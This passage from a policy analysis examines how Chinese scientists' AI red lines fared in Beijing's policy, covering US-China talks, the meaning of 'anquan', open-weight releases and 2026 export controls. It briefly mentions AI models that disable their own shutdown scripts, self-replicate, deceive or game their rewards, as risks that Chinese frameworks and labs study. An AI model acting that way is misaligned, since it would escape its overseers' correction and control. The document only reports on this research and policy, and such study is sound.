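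| Countries share warning signs of AI-enabled attacks | Channel for AI incidents | "Incident" is undefined |
| Mandatory screening of synthetic genetic material | None announced | No public commitment on biology |
| Loss of control as a future risk | Xi's demand for human control | Xi's wording is older than IDAIS |

Most of the overlap is with Bessent's account of the talks. Sheehan suggested that Chinese officials have long been more sceptical than Americans about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Gewirtz disagreed, arguing that the party constantly plans for catastrophe. Chinese diplomats had mentioned terrorists and AI as early as 2023. Still, if the London statement influenced the agenda, its Western signatories may have done more than the Chinese ones, by speaking to officials in Washington.

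Anthropic's Mythos model is a simpler explanation. The London dialogue ended on 19 April, less than four weeks before Trump arrived in Beijing, and Tsinghua AIR posted its notice on 27 May, after he had left. Participants could have sent the text to officials privately before then, but Gewirtz says the administration changed its attitude when Anthropic began briefing it on Mythos. The scientists seem to have been reacting to the same development. They wrote, without naming a model, that AI could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser.

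An essay published on 13 May by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign-policy think tank, is rare evidence of what Chinese analysts were reading. It cited Mythos and the International AI Safety Report, and warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Bengio, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had all worked on that report or its first edition, so the work of some of the scientists behind IDAIS reached Chinese foreign-policy analysts through the report rather than through the dialogues.

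The London statement is graded "compatible" with the agenda of the 2026 talks. Its ideas could plausibly have reached the talks through Fu's and Xue's contacts, and the September agreements came five months after it. But none of the ideas it shares with the agenda is distinctive, and the new hacking capabilities explain most of them. Neither government is known to have raised the red lines on replication, power seeking or deception in the talks.

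## What stops or changes a red line on its way

The scientists in the dialogues asked for prohibitions, but Chinese officials have mostly issued warnings, advice and monitoring plans. The reasons are similar in each case, and most would apply even if the scientists convinced every official in Beijing.

### Who gets heard, and what they can afford to say

Chinese leaders and their staff choose who advises them. Party staff, for example, chose Zheng Nanning to lecture the Politburo. Officials who already worry about AI are more likely to invite Andrew Yao, so his visit may later look like the cause of their worry. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the leaders also wanted to hear from industry. Within weeks, according to Singer and colleagues, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping.

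An invitation is therefore weak evidence that an adviser changed anyone's mind. But an adviser who agrees with his hosts can affect what they do, because once officials have decided to act on a danger, they need someone to work out the details.

Advisers also want to be invited back. Singer and colleagues point out that Chinese university presidents are generally party officials and that universities keep their research in line with national priorities. A Tsinghua professor who attacked a ministry's AI policy might therefore harm both his institute and his own access. In the warnings described above, neither Yao nor Xue criticises a Chinese ministry or company.

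Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this restrains advisers, because they cannot count the warnings that advisers decide not to give. Advisers can evidently describe the danger in extreme terms. At the opening of the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. A year later he met a member of the Politburo. An adviser would probably risk more by saying that a particular Chinese company should not have released its latest model.

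### Words with more than one meaning

Because *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, officials can adopt the scientists' vocabulary without adopting their concerns. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) gives an example from standards that the CAC, China's internet regulator, released in March 2025. They require a developer to test its chatbot with at least 2,000 questions and update them monthly. The drafters listed 31 main risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. One set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, tests whether a model treats Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to that unity.

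One of these standards is apparently the final version of the draft from which TC260 had dropped its warning about long-term risks. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the Chinese safety commitments of December 2024 contributed to the standards, as did two scientists who had written about international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. Evidently, the same people can work on both catastrophic risk and political censorship, and use the word *anquan* for both.

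"Controllable" (可控) is just as flexible. At the April 2025 Politburo session, Xi called for "autonomous and controllable" (自主可控) AI hardware and software (Johnson 2025, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*). In that phrase, the word refers to China controlling its own technology, so that no foreign supplier can cut off access. A model built entirely from Chinese chips and code would meet the requirement even if it resisted being shut down.

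In *Red Lines*, a study of the threat that Chinese AI poses to American security, Remler (2026) finds the same problem in the second version of TC260's framework. The framework lists "supply chain safety" and "challenges to existing social order" among the safety risks. He concludes that China's AI governance is an instrument of political control, and that Chinese officials leave "AI safety" undefined abroad to hide this.

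That is a fair description of the binding rules, most of which concern content. It is less accurate for the framework, which also covers self-copying AI and, as of 2026, models that disable their own shutdown scripts, and these have little to do with censorship. The ambiguity of *anquan* may help the advisers, who can list a new danger under a heading that officials already approve. But it also lets a company or ministry claim progress on *anquan* without doing anything about that danger.

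### Why a ban becomes a risk to manage

A red line is supposed to hold whatever the benefit of crossing it. This fits badly with the basic principle in Chinese policy that officials must pursue development and security together. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces the principle to a 2014 statement by Xi, who called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. China's regulation on generative AI likewise requires the state to give the two equal emphasis. Monitoring, risk grading and emergency plans suit officials who must balance the two, because these measures address a danger without giving up any benefit in advance.

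A ban on a behaviour such as self-replication is also harder to write than an entry on a list of risks, because the ban needs a definition of the behaviour, a test for it, and an agency with the power to punish violations. The scientists' red lines leave much of this open, so a ministry would have to supply it.

Chinese officials write flat prohibitions when they want to, so these difficulties do not fully explain the absence of red lines. In October 2026, for example, the commerce and science ministries proposed banning the export of 14 technologies. It seems more likely that no official with enough power has wanted to ban the behaviours on the scientists' list. The preference for softer measures is also not unique to China. By the time of the London dialogue, the scientists themselves were proposing thresholds and delays.

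Economic growth is the strongest competing goal. The CAC's first draft of the generative AI regulation was more restrictive than the final version of July 2023, which introduced the language about equal emphasis. Singer and colleagues connect the change to the party's wish to revive the economy after the COVID-19 lockdowns. In August 2025 the State Council's "AI+" plan set goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson argues that Chinese leaders now want artificial general intelligence as well as useful applications, and believe that progress on each helps the other. If he is right, the advisers are asking for limits on a technology the state is trying to build.

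The ministries' different interests make a ban even less likely. The industry ministry wants strong companies, the CAC wants control over content, and the commerce ministry wants exports without losing key technology. A ban would probably need all of them to agree, while a single ministry can commission a study of the danger.

Singer and colleagues suggest that a major incident could turn Chinese leaders' attention from innovation back to risk, and that these leaders would worry more about a dangerous system in a Chinese laboratory than about one abroad. But officials have a reason to wait if they believe, as several Chinese experts told Webster, that the Americans would probably run into extraordinary dangers first because their models are more advanced.

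### Open-weight models

All these pressures affect China's policy on open-weight models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, anyone with enough computing power can download, modify and run the model, and nobody can recall the copies. The American standards agency NIST (2026) found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 might resist some attacks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that users who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards.

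Two prominent IDAIS signatories have publicly disagreed about open models. Yoshua Bengio, a co-founder of the dialogues, had warned that publishing increasingly powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Fu Ying challenged him in February 2025 in her newspaper article introducing CnAISDA to foreign readers. According to Singer and colleagues, she accepted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find.

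Fu's argument does not contradict the five red lines, none of which mentions open release. It fits less well with the initiative CnAISDA presented in Paris the same week, which called for ways to curb the distribution of dangerous models. Her article appeared within weeks of DeepSeek's success with an open model, when her position was very convenient for China. She may have been staying within party priorities, but many Western researchers make the same argument without any such pressure, so she may simply believe it.

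The precautions that the London signatories proposed in April 2026, such as filtering training data and delaying some releases, would allow open release to continue. But developers have to take them before releasing a model, because no one can undo a release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly recommends that developers open a model only when they have credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks.

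Three months later, Xi supported open source at the World AI Conference. The day before, the Chinese company Moonshot had announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) quotes Xi urging his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Webster warns against reading the speech as an unconditional endorsement. The phrase "open source and openness" dates from a 2017 plan, written before large language models existed, and Xi's next point was about security and controllability.

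Open release has advantages for a country short of advanced chips. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Liang told investors in May that China had only five per cent of America's computing power. Publishing weights lets developers around the world improve Chinese models and helps Chinese chipmakers adapt their chips to those models. It also helps Chinese technology spread in developing countries.

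*Anquan* is also an argument for open release. Cheung and Wang explain that banks, ministries and the armed forces can run an open model offline on secret data, without depending on a supplier that might cut them off. Gu Lingyun, a scholar at Peking University, argued both sides at a roundtable convened by a court in May 2026. He described open weights as infrastructure with implications for sovereignty, but worried that nobody could recall them once released. An official told to maximise *anquan* could reasonably support either openness or restriction.

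Other Chinese scholars have proposed compromises. At the same roundtable, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers of models. Developers would register basic models with the government, advanced models would need a security assessment, and models that bear on national security would in principle stay closed. Huang Li, whose research has state funding, wants to forbid the release of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. Her list resembles two of the five red lines but covers only publication.

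Companies have also begun to delay some releases. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This resembles the delay the London signatories had proposed, but it was short, the company itself chose it, and Anthropic had set a more prominent example in April by restricting access to Mythos.

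The government's own proposal followed on 16 October, when the commerce and science ministries published draft export controls covering 23 AI technologies. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), the draft would restrict the export of a large model's core technology if training took at least 10^26 operations, if the model had at least two trillion parameters, or if its abilities ranked among the world's top ten. The scientists' red lines lacked measurable thresholds of this kind.

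However, their main purpose seems to be keeping important technology under Chinese control. 荣 connects the draft to Manus, an AI agent company that developed its product in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to be bought by Meta before the Chinese government blocked the sale. He describes the new policy as putting "technological sovereignty first" (技术主权优先). Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also speak of preventing the loss of core technology.

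*Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry said its draft AI export controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software autonomously. The draft would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code. This overlaps with the red line on cyberattacks, but an export ban would not stop a company from building such systems in China, and the scientists did not want them to exist anywhere.

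The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source release. 荣 therefore expects Kimi K3 and the open version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max to escape the restrictions, although both exceed two trillion parameters. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above the limit but is not exempt, because Baidu has kept it closed. From the scientists' point of view this is backwards, because developers can still withdraw a model only if it is closed. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 was likewise available for download by the time the ministries proposed restricting tools that find security flaws.

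New releases may face more scrutiny. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account affiliated with state media announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. Registration gives officials a chance to object before publication, which is the kind of power the Beijing signatories wanted. But it is an export procedure, and the ministries have promised simplified licensing for open-source technology. A Concordia AI headline described the controls as "not the end of open weight".

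The export draft is graded "compatible". It came six months after the London statement, and Xue's committee advises one of the two ministries behind the draft. But the aim of protecting Chinese technology explains most of the draft, and the commerce ministry said it had drawn on common international practice.

### Is Beijing sincere about AI safety?

Some American analysts think these compromises show China's real interests. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, argued before the May 2026 summit that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 talks in Geneva, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He believes Chinese leaders see such talks as a way to obtain technology and catch up.

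He also points to China's long refusal to accept substantive nuclear arms control. American and Soviet leaders signed their first agreements on crisis communication and nuclear testing within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, and he thinks Chinese leaders lack a comparable experience. In his view, the agreement on human control of nuclear weapons is a poor model for AI safety because it did not limit China's AI development.

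McGuire's evidence is good on the narrow question of whether China would accept binding limits on its most advanced models. The September agreements do not refute him, since a channel for reporting incidents does not limit anyone's development. But his account of Geneva comes from one side, and it supports his case for tighter export controls. The Chinese delegation also included the science and industry ministries, not only diplomats. Washington has not offered binding limits either, so China has not had to accept or refuse a mutual limit.

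The main evidence of sincerity is what Chinese institutions do at home. In autumn 2025 Concordia AI reported new papers by Chinese researchers on measuring the risk of AI agents replicating themselves, defending models against malicious modification, and making models forget harmful data. CAICT now tests models for deception and loss of control. In October 2026 Concordia AI's headlines included a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from gaming their rewards. Foreign diplomats pay little attention to most of this work, so a wish to impress them does not explain it well.

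But a laboratory can study self-replication and still publish a model capable of it. The domestic research is good evidence that Chinese scientists and some officials take the danger seriously, but it only weakly suggests that the government would give up a useful capability because of it.

Open-weight releases offer a better test. Webster notes that the government could have stopped Chinese companies from publishing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and infers that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. If they blocked the release of a leading Chinese model because it could help someone make a pathogen or might escape control, sceptics would find the decision hard to dismiss as diplomacy. But officials might block a release privately, and the company might then give a commercial reason for keeping its model closed.

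### Credit and foreign attention

Chinese official texts rarely name the people behind their ideas. If a ministry adopted a ban on publishing models that help people make biological weapons, foreigners might credit the IDAIS signatories, even though the idea could have come from Huang Li or the ministry's own staff. Leaving the source unnamed may sometimes be necessary for an idea to be adopted. Singer and colleagues argue that ideas about AI safety spread more easily when a country can adopt them as its own. They cite the commitments Chinese companies made after the Seoul summit.

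Foreigners also hear disproportionately from Chinese experts who speak English, attend meetings abroad and sign joint statements. CnAISDA reinforced this by giving several of them a platform. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes three scientists, Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, who were among the most vocal on safety but received less Western coverage than some of their colleagues. Two of the three headed major state-backed laboratories. Singer and colleagues, who are fairly optimistic about CnAISDA, still say it represents a minority position in Chinese AI policy.

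Yao and Xue have standing at home, as Xi's letter and Xue's committee post show. But anyone who looks for Chinese influence by starting with the IDAIS signatories will find signatories more often than their rivals. On open-weight models, one of the few issues where China might prohibit something, the rules that Cheung and Wang describe came mostly from legal scholars. When the commerce ministry discussed limits on the most advanced models in 2026, it called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu.
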